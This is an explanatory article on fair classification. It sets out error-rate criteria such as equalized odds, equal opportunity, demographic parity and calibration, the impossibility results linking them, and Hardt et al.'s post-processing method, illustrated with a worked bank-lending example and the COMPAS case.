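# Equalising Error Rates Across Groups: Post-processing (Hardt et al. 2016) and the Reductions Approach (Agarwal et al. 2018)

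## Classifiers, groups and error rates

A classifier is a rule that sorts people into two classes using recorded facts about them. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, and courts use them to judge which defendants are likely to reoffend. Developers usually build a classifier with a machine learning algorithm, which looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases with known outcomes. A rule that makes few mistakes overall may still have a much higher error rate for women than for men, or for black applicants than for white ones. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed many ways to equalise these rates.

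Two of the proposals have become standard. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) adjust the decisions of an already trained classifier separately for each group. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) train a new classifier with a limit on how much error rates may differ between groups.

### The parts of a classifier

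In a lending problem, the *features*, X, are what the bank has on file about an applicant, such as income, past payments and the size of the loan. The *label*, Y, is the outcome the bank wants to predict, with Y = 1 for repayment, the favourable outcome, and Y = 0 for default. The *protected attribute*, A, is the recorded characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups being compared. A may be one of the features. If it is left out, a classifier's predictions can still depend on it indirectly, because other features carry some of the same information. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of postcodes, which often correlate with race.

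Most classifiers make decisions in two steps. A model first gives each applicant a *score*, a number that is higher when repayment looks more likely. Everyone whose score is above a *threshold* then gets the loan. The best possible score is the *Bayes-optimal score*, the true probability that Y = 1 given everything on file.

The best threshold depends on the *loss*, the cost the bank attaches to each kind of mistake. Suppose an applicant will repay with probability r. Refusing the loan costs the bank r × c₁ on average, where c₁ is the cost of turning away a good borrower. Granting it costs (1 − r) × c₀, where c₀ is the cost of a default. Lending therefore costs less when r exceeds c₀ / (c₀ + c₁). If the two costs are equal, the threshold is one half, and minimising the loss means minimising the number of errors. In their study of American credit scores, Hardt and colleagues assume that a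 default costs the lender 82/18 (about 4.6) times as much as turning away a good borrower. That lender sets the threshold at an 82% chance of repayment.

Training picks one classifier from a *family of classifiers*, such as all linear threshold rules, decision trees of a given size, or neural networks of a given layout. The family limits what training can find. For example, a linear rule adds up features, each with a fixed weight, so it cannot count the same feature in favour of some applicants and against others.

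Two rates describe a classifier's mistakes. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of people with Y = 1 whom it accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people with Y = 0 whom it accepts. Some authors report the false negative rate, which is 1 − TPR. The *base rate* is the share of a group with Y = 1, so it describes the group and not the classifier.

Raising the threshold can lower the TPR and the FPR but never raise them. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal processing) plots the TPR (vertical axis) against the FPR (horizontal axis) at each threshold. It runs from the corner (0, 0), where the bank refuses everyone, to the corner (1, 1), where it accepts everyone. If a score is no better than guessing, its curve is the diagonal between these corners. The further the curve bends towards the upper left, the better the score separates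 people who repay from people who default.

### A bank with two groups of applicants

A bank has 1,500 applicants. Group 1 has 1,000 of them, of whom 600 would repay. Group 2 has 500, of whom 200 would repay. The bank's classifier has an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, but its TPR is 0.8 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
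| Would repay, accepted | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Would repay, refused (error) | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Would default, accepted (error) | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Would default, refused | 320 | 240 | 560 |
| Errors | 200 | 140 | 340 |
| Error rate | 20% | 28% | 22.7% |

The classifier makes 340 errors in 1,500 decisions, or 22.7%. This overall rate hides that the bank refuses one in five good borrowers in group 1 and two in five in group 2. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that an overall figure can hide such differences wherever the dominant group outnumbers the other. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) reports the same problem in facial recognition for law enforcement, where a high accuracy figure hides differences between demographic groups in both kinds of error.

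Gaps of this kind drew public attention in 2016, when ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that these were the wrong rates to compare and that a given rating was about equally reliable for both races. A re-analysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a data-processing error that had inflated the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the disputed error rates.

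### Why accuracy alone leaves the rates unequal

Different base rates are enough to produce a gap in error rates, even when nobody intends one and every prediction is as good as it can be. Suppose each applicant's file is either strong or weak, and that in every group 80% of people with strong files repay and 30% of people with weak files do. The most accurate rule lends only to people with strong files. Now let 60 of every 100 applicants in one group have strong files, and 20 of every 100 in another, which makes the base rates of repayment 60% and 40%. In the first group, the bank accepts 48 of the 60 applicants who would repay and 12 of the 40 who would not, giving a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3. In the second, it accepts 16 of 40 and 4 of 60, giving a TPR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0.07. The error rates are far apart even though applicants with the same kind of file get the same decision and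 the probabilities behind those decisions are exactly right. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, regard such gaps as expected wherever the distribution of risk differs between groups.

A score that takes group membership into account behaves in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two equal groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. A signal separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups, and the score is the correct probability of being positive given the signal and the group. Whenever the same threshold is applied to both groups, the group with the higher base rate has the higher FPR and the higher TPR, because someone from the other group needs a stronger signal to reach the same score.

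The pattern also appears in real data. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 32,561 census records from the Adult data set to predict incomes above $50,000. The features did not include sex. The FPR was 0.111 for men and 0.033 for women, and the TPR was about 0.61 for men and 0.55 for women. Both rates were lower for women, who were less likely to have a high income. Outside managerial jobs, 9% of women earned more than $50,000, compared with 26% of men. The TPR gap is less certain than the FPR gap because the confidence intervals for men and women overlap.

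However, different base rates cannot fully explain the bank's unequal error rates. If its score separated good from bad borrowers equally well in both groups, as the signal does in the simulation, both groups would lie on the same ROC curve, and an FPR of 0.2 would give the same TPR in each. Instead, the TPR at that FPR is 0.8 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2, so the score is worse there at separating good from bad borrowers in group 2.

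This happens when features predict less well for some people than for others. Morgenstern and Roth (2021), in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, describe a college that looks for talent by counting advanced science courses on high-school records. The count is informative for applicants from wealthy schools that offer many such courses. It is much less informative for applicants from schools that offer few or none, because talented and ordinary students alike have none on their records. Hardt and colleagues found a similar weakness in credit scores. They drew separate ROC curves for four racial groups from a sample of 301,536 scores from 2003, and found that the scores predicted default more accurately for white borrowers than for any of the minority groups. In the census data, Chen and colleagues found that among people in executive and managerial jobs, the classifier missed 41% of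 the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. They suggest that the recorded variables may explain men's salaries in those jobs better than women's.

Group size also affects error rates. An algorithm that minimises total errors gains more by fitting a large group than a small one, which Pessach and Shmueli (2020), in a survey of the field, list among the main causes of unfairness. Morgenstern and Roth give an extreme example. In the majority group, which is two thirds of the population, a single yes-or-no feature always equals the label. In the remaining third, it is always the opposite of the label. If the classifier may not use group membership, the most accurate rule is to follow the feature. This rule misclassifies everyone in the minority and no one in the majority, so its overall error rate is one third.

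The bank is a less extreme example. If it refused all 500 applicants in group 2 without reading their files, it would make 200 errors in that group instead of 140, but its overall error rate would rise only from 22.7% to 26.7%. A lender may well decide that a small group, in the words of Hardt and colleagues, "may not be worth figuring out how to classify".

Small groups also provide fewer examples, and a rule learned from few examples depends heavily on who happened to be in the sample. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the census training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap in false negative rates between men and women shrank by 40%. But smaller groups do not always have higher error rates. In their study of 25,879 intensive-care patients, the model predicted deaths most accurately for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the total, rather than for the white majority. Black and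 Hispanic patients died at nearly the same rate, about 11% and 10%, but the model's error rates for the two groups were still very different.

Chen and colleagues bring these causes together in one equation. Averaged over possible training samples, the gap between two groups' error rates is

gap = | (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |

where the subscripts mark the groups. N, the noise, is the error that remains even for the best rule one could base on the recorded features, and the effect of unequal base rates belongs here. B, the bias, is the extra error that arises when the family of classifiers contains no rule that suits the group. V, the variance, is the part due to the accident of sampling. The split has practical value because each term has its own remedy: more examples reduce variance, a richer family reduces bias, and only new features reduce noise. For the census data the authors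 extrapolated to an unlimited supply of records and estimated that gaps of about 0.04 in the false negative rate and 0.08 in the FPR would remain. More data of the same kind would therefore help, but would not close the gap.

### The batch setting

Both Hardt and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues work in the *batch setting*, in which a developer learns a classifier once from a fixed set of examples. Each example is a triple (X, A, Y) giving a person's features, group and label. The examples are independent draws from one probability distribution, which represents the population, and the developer will use the classifier on people from the same distribution. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in their textbook chapter *Classification* that this set-up also assumes the decision cannot change the outcome. That assumption fails when a school offers extra help to a student whom a classifier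 has marked as likely to drop out, and the student stays as a result.

These conditions are hard for a bank to meet. It learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no labels for the applicants it refused. Next year's applicants may also differ from last year's. Both methods' guarantees hold for the population the sample represents, and weaken when the bank lends to a different population.

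### Where to intervene

Pessach and Shmueli sort methods for narrowing a gap between groups by whether they act on the data, the training or the output. Methods that act on the data change some labels, give some examples more weight, or alter the features before training. Methods that act on the training add a penalty or constraint to the search for a classifier. Methods that act on the output leave the trained model unchanged and alter the decisions based on its output.

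Hardt and colleagues adjust a model's output. Their method requires the model's scores or decisions, the protected attribute and the labels, but not the features, so a lender can apply it to a credit score bought from a company that keeps its formula secret. Agarwal and colleagues change how the model is trained. Their method requires the features and a learning algorithm that can give some mistakes more weight than others, but it works with any family of classifiers for which such an algorithm exists.

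For the bank with TPRs of 0.8 and 0.6, post-processing would keep the existing score and change who gets a loan at a given score in each group. The reductions approach would retrain the classifier with a larger penalty for refusing people in group 2 who would have repaid.

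## Equalized odds, equal opportunity and the criteria they compete with

The bank must choose which rates to equalize before it adjusts its decisions or retrains its classifier. Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria, *equalized odds* and *equal opportunity*. Both compare people who have the same label but belong to different groups.

### The two criteria

Write Ŷ for the classifier's decision, with Ŷ = 1 for acceptance. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. Among people who would repay, knowing someone's group then gives no help in guessing whether the bank accepted them, and the same holds among people who would default. The definition works for any number of groups and any kind of label. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, it comes down to two equations:

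Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 2)

The first equation requires equal TPRs across the groups, and the second requires equal FPRs. The bank's classifier has an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, so it satisfies the second equation, but its TPRs are 0.8 and 0.6, so it doesn't satisfy the first.

Equal opportunity consists of the first equation alone. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the bank may approve future defaulters at different rates in different groups. This is enough when the only injustice at issue is rejecting someone who deserved acceptance and a wrong acceptance mainly harms the decision-maker, but not when both mistakes harm the person concerned. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of predicting heart disease, where a false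 alarm leads to unnecessary medical attention and a missed case delays treatment.

Equal opportunity also depends on which outcome is labelled 1. In detention decisions, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* singles out the error of holding a person who would not have offended. If Y = 1 means not offending and acceptance means release, equal opportunity equalises the rate of this error across groups. Researchers on criminal risk usually use Y = 1 for reoffending instead, and call the same error a false positive. Equalized odds is the same under either coding because it equalises the rates of both kinds of error.

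A perfect predictor, with Ŷ = Y for everyone, has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates. Hardt and colleagues count this as a main attraction of the criterion, because a developer who improves the predictions in every group also moves closer to equal error rates. Useless classifiers can satisfy it too. A bank that refuses everyone has a TPR and an FPR of 0 in both groups, and a bank that lends by lottery gives everyone the same chance of a loan, whatever their group or label.

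### Ignoring the group, or equalising acceptance

A simpler idea is to leave the protected attribute out of the features. The Stanford MSE 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes reading the feature list as the easiest check to do and the hardest to defend. The approach fails because other features, such as postcodes, can stand in for the missing attribute. Even a rule that made no use of race, directly or through other features, could have unequal error rates. In the credit data, with a single cutoff score of 620, black borrowers who would not default are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers who would not default.

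*Demographic parity* requires equal acceptance rates in every group, regardless of the labels. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to it, which they credit to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. First, it permits careless treatment of one group. The bank could accept the 500 best-scoring applicants in group 1 and choose 250 applicants at random from group 2. Half of each group would get a loan, but good borrowers in group 2 would have no better chance than bad ones. This can happen without malice if the bank has little data on group 2. Second, demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A bank that could foresee every outcome would accept 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. It could equalise those rates only by turning away people who would repay or lending to people who would default.

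Demographic parity, though, has the practical advantage of requiring no true labels. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks use it. The bank has no labels for the applicants it refused, so it cannot calculate its TPR, but it can still compare acceptance rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

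A classifier can rarely satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. With p for a group's base rate, the group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their acceptance rates differ by

(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR, in which case the classifier does no better than chance. Bargh and colleagues illustrate the second case with 8,000 mortgage applications, where 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. A classifier with a TPR and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups satisfies both criteria, but it accepts 30% of applicants whether or not they would repay on time.

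### Equalized odds for a score

Equalized odds applies to scores as well as decisions. A score R satisfies it if R and A are independent conditional on Y. Every threshold then gives the same TPR and FPR in both groups, so their ROC curves are identical. A lender using such a score can apply any single cutoff to both groups, say 600, and its decisions will satisfy equalized odds.

Hardt and colleagues distinguish this from the weaker condition that the curves *match*, meaning that they pass through the same points, but possibly at different thresholds. Suppose a lender has a score with identical curves and adds 20 points to everyone in group 1. The two curves still coincide, but group 1 now reaches at 620 the point that group 2 reaches at 600, so any common cutoff favours group 1. The simulated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30% has curves of this kind, which is why a single threshold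 gave the groups different error rates.

### Predictive parity and calibration

The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of the bank's accepted applicants who repay. *Predictive parity* requires the same PPV in every group. Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that it satisfied predictive parity. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that the PPV tends to matter more to decision-makers, who see only the decision and must act on it, while error rates may matter more to applicants.

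For a score, the corresponding criterion is *calibration within groups*. A score is calibrated if, among the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% have Y = 1, and likewise for every other score. Without calibration, people with the same score can have different chances of repaying depending on their group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) warn in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this gives a decision-maker an incentive to treat them differently. A looser version requires only that the share of people with Y = 1 at each score be the same in every group, even if that share differs from the score. This version applies to COMPAS, which rates defendants from 1 to 10 instead of giving a probability.

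*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) found that a low prediction error often implies calibration by group. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce calibration, which Northpointe appealed to, rather than the equal error rates ProPublica looked for.

Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a bank accepts everyone with a calibrated score above one half, and every accepted applicant scores either 0.9 or 0.6. If four fifths of those accepted in one group score 0.9, but only one fifth in another group do, the groups' PPVs are 0.84 and 0.66. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that thresholding even the true probabilities can violate predictive parity.

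| Criterion | What must be equal in every group | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR | Separation, error rate balance |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | |
| Demographic parity | Acceptance rate | Independence, statistical parity |
| Predictive parity | PPV | |
| Calibration within groups | Share with Y = 1 at each score, which must equal the score | Sufficiency (the looser version) |

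### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The PPV depends on the base rate as well as on the error rates. In a group with base rate p, the bank accepts a share p × TPR of the group who will repay and a share (1 − p) × FPR who will default. Therefore

PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

The ratio of bad to good borrowers among those accepted is

(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

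Solving for the FPR gives the identity that Chouldechova used:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, the right-hand side differs between them, so their FPRs must differ too.

Suppose the bank reaches equalized odds with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.6 | 0.4 |
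| Accepted, would repay | 360 | 120 |
| Accepted, would default | 80 | 60 |
| PPV | 360/440 = 0.818 | 120/180 = 0.667 |

One in three accepted borrowers in group 2 defaults, compared with fewer than one in five in group 1. The PPVs under the bank's original decisions were 0.857 and 0.667, so equalising the error rates has narrowed the gap but not closed it. To raise group 2's PPV to 0.818 at the same TPR, the bank would have to cut that group's FPR from 0.2 to 0.089. Accepting more good borrowers instead would not be enough, because even accepting all 200 of them along with the 60 defaulters would raise the PPV to only 0.769.

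Chouldechova applied the identity to 6,150 defendants in the COMPAS data, with Y = 1 for reoffending. The base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the error rates had to differ at any cutoff where the PPVs were equal. Lowering the FPR for black defendants to the white level while keeping the PPVs equal would have raised their false negative rate from the 28% that ProPublica measured to about 70%. Chouldechova argues that it may sometimes be better to give up equal PPVs, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group. Allowing even a small difference in PPV makes a wide range of error rates possible.

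The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists only these two exceptions, but *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* adds a classifier with no false positives. If everyone the bank accepts repays, the PPV is 1 in both groups, and the TPR can be the same in both without being 1. (In the mirror case, which is of no practical use, everyone the bank accepts defaults.)

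Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups among people with Y = 1, and the same among people with Y = 0. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

The proof is short. In a calibrated score, the average over a whole group equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then every group must satisfy

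(1 − p)x + py = p

For the bank's two groups, this gives 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone who would default scores 0. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so the result applies to human judges as well as algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

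The exception for classifiers with no false positives does not apply to this theorem, because calibration covers the applicants the bank refuses as well as those it accepts. If the classifier has no false positives but refuses some good borrowers, the share of refused applicants who would have repaid is higher in the group with the higher base rate.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend the conflict to every pair among independence, separation and sufficiency. When base rates differ, a score that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the label, one that satisfies both separation and sufficiency must be perfect, and no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency. They trace such conflicts to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

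The theorems allow a bank to use a calibrated score and still make decisions with equal error rates, provided it does not also require equal PPVs or equal average scores. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) show that a set of decisions can come from one cutoff on some calibrated score if, in each group, the share of accepted people who have Y = 1 is at least the cutoff and the share of refused people who have Y = 1 is below it.

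The bank's equalized decisions meet this condition at a cutoff of 50%. In group 1, 81.8% of those accepted and 42.9% of those refused would repay, and in group 2 the figures are 66.7% and 25%. If the bank scores each applicant with the repayment rate for their group and decision, the scores are calibrated and the cutoff reproduces its decisions. However, these scores contain much less information about each applicant than a detailed credit score would. The condition also fails for the lender in the credit study, whose cutoff is 82%.

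### Keeping calibration and one error constraint

Pleiss and colleagues asked how much of equalized odds can survive if the score must stay calibrated. They measure errors directly on the score. The generalised FPR is the average score of people with Y = 0, and the generalised false negative rate is the average of 1 − R among people with Y = 1. For a calibrated score in a group with base rate p,

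generalised false negative rate = [(1 − p) / p] × generalised FPR

On a graph of the two rates, all calibrated scores for a group therefore lie on one straight line through the origin, whose slope depends on the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. A developer can still try to equalise one of the rates, or one weighted sum of them, but not two such measures at once.

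If no better score exists for the group with the higher error rate, the only way to equalise that one measure is to make the other group's score worse. The algorithm does this by replacing the scores of a random fraction α of that group with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because people chosen at random repay at the base rate. Suppose the generalised false negative rates are 0.3 and 0.2, and the group with 0.2 has a base rate of 0.6. Giving everyone in that group a score of 0.6 would raise its rate to 0.4, so the bank has to replace half the scores to reach 0.3.

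Pleiss and colleagues show that no calibrated method can achieve the same equality with fewer errors. They find this troubling because nobody in the worse-served group gains, while randomly chosen people in the other group lose the benefit of their own records.

Sometimes even this is impossible. With the four scores above, good borrowers have an average score of 0.66 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2. Replacing scores in group 1 can lower its good borrowers' average only to the base rate of 0.6, so the two averages cannot be made equal.

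Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem with COMPAS. Matching the generalised FPR of black defendants would have required a score for white defendants that was worse than giving each of them the group's base rate. On the census income data, the method equalised the generalised false negative rates of men and women but widened the gap in their generalised FPRs. The only data on which it did little harm were heart-disease records of 906 adults, where middle-aged and older patients already had nearly the same weighted error. Pleiss and colleagues advise choosing between calibration and equal error rates in most practical settings and, where possible, collecting better data on the group with more errors.

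### When people respond to the stakes

All these results treat the base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider people who choose their own label in anticipation of the decision, as taxpayers do when they decide whether to comply with the law. Compliance costs a person c, and a favourable decision is worth r, which Penn and Patty call the *stakes*. Someone who complies receives the favourable decision with probability TPR, and someone who does not comply receives it with probability FPR. A person therefore complies if

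c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

An institution can use this response to make the base rates equal. It equalises the TPR and FPR across groups, then sets each group's stakes so that both comply at the same rate. With equal base rates, the PPVs are equal too. Penn and Patty prove that such stakes always exist in their model, and that they need not discourage compliance in either group. The impossibility theorems still hold, because equal base rates are one of their exceptions.

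The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. In their first example, compliance costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other. Without any incentive, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. If the TPR is 0.6 and the FPR 0.2, stakes of 0 for the first group and 2.5 for the second bring compliance to 50% in both. Whenever compliance costs are uniformly higher in one group, as here, the stakes have to differ to equalise compliance.

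Equal stakes can equalise compliance when neither group faces uniformly higher costs. In a second example, costs are more spread out in the first group, and a large enough common reward brings compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third, the only common stakes that equalise compliance are negative. The institution in effect punishes people for complying, and compliance falls to 16% in both groups.

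Penn and Patty limit the argument to behaviour that people can still change when they learn how the institution will classify them. They name tax compliance and eligibility for benefits as suitable cases, and exclude medical diagnoses and past criminal history.

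## Post-processing a trained model

The model accepts 560 of the 1,000 applicants in group 1 and 180 of the 500 in group 2. Its TPR is 0.8 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2, and its FPR is 0.2 in both. The bank can close the TPR gap with the method of Hardt et al. (2016), which overrules some of the model's decisions at random.

### Four acceptance probabilities

At this stage the bank uses only the model's decision and the applicant's group. Hardt and colleagues call a rule that depends only on these and chance a *derived predictor*. There are two possible decisions and two groups, so the rule consists of four acceptance probabilities. In each group, let u be the probability that an applicant accepted by the model gets a loan, and v the probability that an applicant refused by the model gets one. The model's own decisions correspond to u = 1 and v = 0.

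A group's new error rates follow from its old ones:

new FPR = u × FPR + v × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = u × TPR + v × (1 − TPR)

If the bank tossed a fair coin to decide on each group 1 applicant the model accepts, and refused everyone in the group the model rejects (u = 0.5, v = 0), the group's FPR would halve to 0.1 and its TPR would halve to 0.4.

Without random draws, the bank could do only four things with a group. Each puts the group at one point on the graph of TPR against FPR:

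| Rule | u | v | Group 1 (FPR, TPR) | Group 2 (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Keep the model's decisions | 1 | 0 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.6) |
| Reverse the model's decisions | 0 | 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Accept everyone | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both formulas are linear in u and v, so any other choice of probabilities gives a weighted average of these four points. These averages fill a parallelogram with the four points as its corners, called the *convex hull* of the points. Hardt and colleagues prove that a derived predictor can put a group at any point in its hull but nowhere outside it.

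Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both hulls. Group 2's parallelogram lies inside group 1's because the model separates good from bad borrowers less well in group 2. The bank can therefore choose any point in group 2's parallelogram. With more than two groups, the point would have to lie in every group's hull.

### The best point for equalized odds

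Many of these points are useless, including the one where the bank refuses everyone. The bank wants the point with the smallest loss. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the loss is the number of errors. The two groups together contain 800 people who would repay and 700 who would default, so at a common point the bank makes

800 × (1 − TPR) + 700 × FPR

errors. This quantity is linear in the four acceptance probabilities, and so are the two equations that make the rates equal. Finding the best derived predictor is therefore a *linear program*, the problem of minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. *Fairness under Competition* (2025), which uses the same program, points out that the optimum never lies strictly inside the region of allowed points. For the bank it is enough to check the four corners of group 2's parallelogram. Refusing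 everyone gives 800 errors, accepting everyone gives 700, and reversing the model gives 1,040. The model's own point for group 2, (0.2, 0.6), gives 460.

Group 2 is already at that point, so its decisions stay as they are. To bring group 1 there, the bank solves

0.2u + 0.8v = 0.2

0.8u + 0.2v = 0.6

and finds u = 0.733 and v = 0.067. It refuses about a quarter of the applicants in group 1 whom the model accepts, and accepts one in fifteen of those whom the model refuses. The number of good borrowers with a loan in group 1 falls from 480 to 360, while the number of defaulters with a loan stays at 80. The overall error rate rises from 22.7% to 30.7%. All 120 additional errors fall on group 1, and nobody in group 2 gets a different decision.

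Reaching a common point can also require changes in both groups. If neither hull contained the other, their edges would cross, and the best common point could be where they cross. If that point were away from the corners of both hulls, the bank would need random draws in both groups.

The optimum also depends on the loss. Moving from refusing everyone to (0.2, 0.6) gains the bank 480 good borrowers and 140 defaulters. If a default costs more than about 3.4 times as much as turning away a good borrower, this move increases the bank's loss. In the credit study of Hardt and colleagues, the ratio is about 4.6. If that lender had only this model's yes-or-no decisions, it would minimise its loss under equalized odds by refusing all 1,500 applicants.

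### The best points for equal opportunity

For equal opportunity, the program drops the equation for the FPR, so the groups need the same TPR but can have different FPRs. For any given TPR, the bank picks the lowest FPR for each group that the group's hull allows.

With equal costs, the best common TPR is 0.8. Suppose the bank starts with both groups at 0.6 and raises the TPR by one percentage point at a time. Each step accepts 8 more good borrowers, but also 1 more defaulter in group 1 and 6 more in group 2, so total errors fall by one. Beyond 0.8, the bank would have to accept people whom the model refuses in group 1 as well as group 2. Each step would then let in 16 more defaulters in group 1, and total errors would rise.

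Group 1 already has a TPR of 0.8, so the bank keeps the model's decisions there. In group 2, the bank accepts everyone the model accepts and a random half of the 320 applicants the model refuses. Those 160 additional loans go to 40 people who repay and 120 who default, which moves group 2 to (0.6, 0.8).

| | Model's decisions | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (FPR, TPR) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) |
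| Group 2 (FPR, TPR) | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Good borrowers refused | 200 | 320 | 160 |
| Defaulters accepted | 140 | 140 | 260 |
| Errors | 340 | 460 | 420 |
| Error rate | 22.7% | 30.7% | 28.0% |

Equal opportunity adds fewer errors than equalized odds does. Its 80 additional errors are in group 2 instead of group 1, and all are loans that people can't repay. After the change, 180 of the 340 borrowers in group 2 default.

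### Starting from a score

A yes-or-no decision doesn't show how close an applicant came to the threshold. When the bank picks 160 refused applicants at random, it treats someone who just missed the threshold like someone with no realistic chance of repaying. If the bank has the model's score, it can tell these applicants apart and choose better.

Suppose the score sorts applicants into four bands, from A (the highest) to D, and the model accepts bands A and B. The last two columns show each group's results if the bank accepts a given band and every band above it.

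| Band | Group 1: repay / default | Group 2: repay / default | Group 1 (FPR, TPR) | Group 2 (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 / 40 | 80 / 30 | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.4) |
| B | 180 / 40 | 40 / 30 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.6) |
| C | 120 / 160 | 40 / 75 | (0.6, 1) | (0.45, 0.8) |
| D | 0 / 160 | 40 / 165 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Each group now has its own ROC curve, with one point per threshold. The bank can reach any point on the straight line between two of these points by choosing at random between their thresholds. The points it can reach this way form the convex hull of the group's curve. Hardt and colleagues ignore everything below the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where decisions are worse than guessing.

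Equalized odds again requires a point that lies in every group's hull. At each FPR, the highest TPR that all groups can reach is the lowest of the groups' own TPRs. The upper edge of the shared region is therefore the *pointwise minimum* of the groups' curves, and serves as the ROC curve of all equalized-odds predictors based on this score. Hardt et al. see this limit as an incentive for developers, who can lower their losses only by predicting better for the group for which the score works worst.

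In the example, group 2's curve is lower throughout, so the bank chooses a point on it. The three thresholds give 550, 460 and 475 errors, so (0.2, 0.6) is again the best point. With many distinct scores, the curve is nearly smooth and the hull is no longer a simple polygon. In that case, Hardt and colleagues find the best point by *ternary search*, which compares the loss at two places in a range, discards the third of the range that cannot contain the minimum, and repeats.

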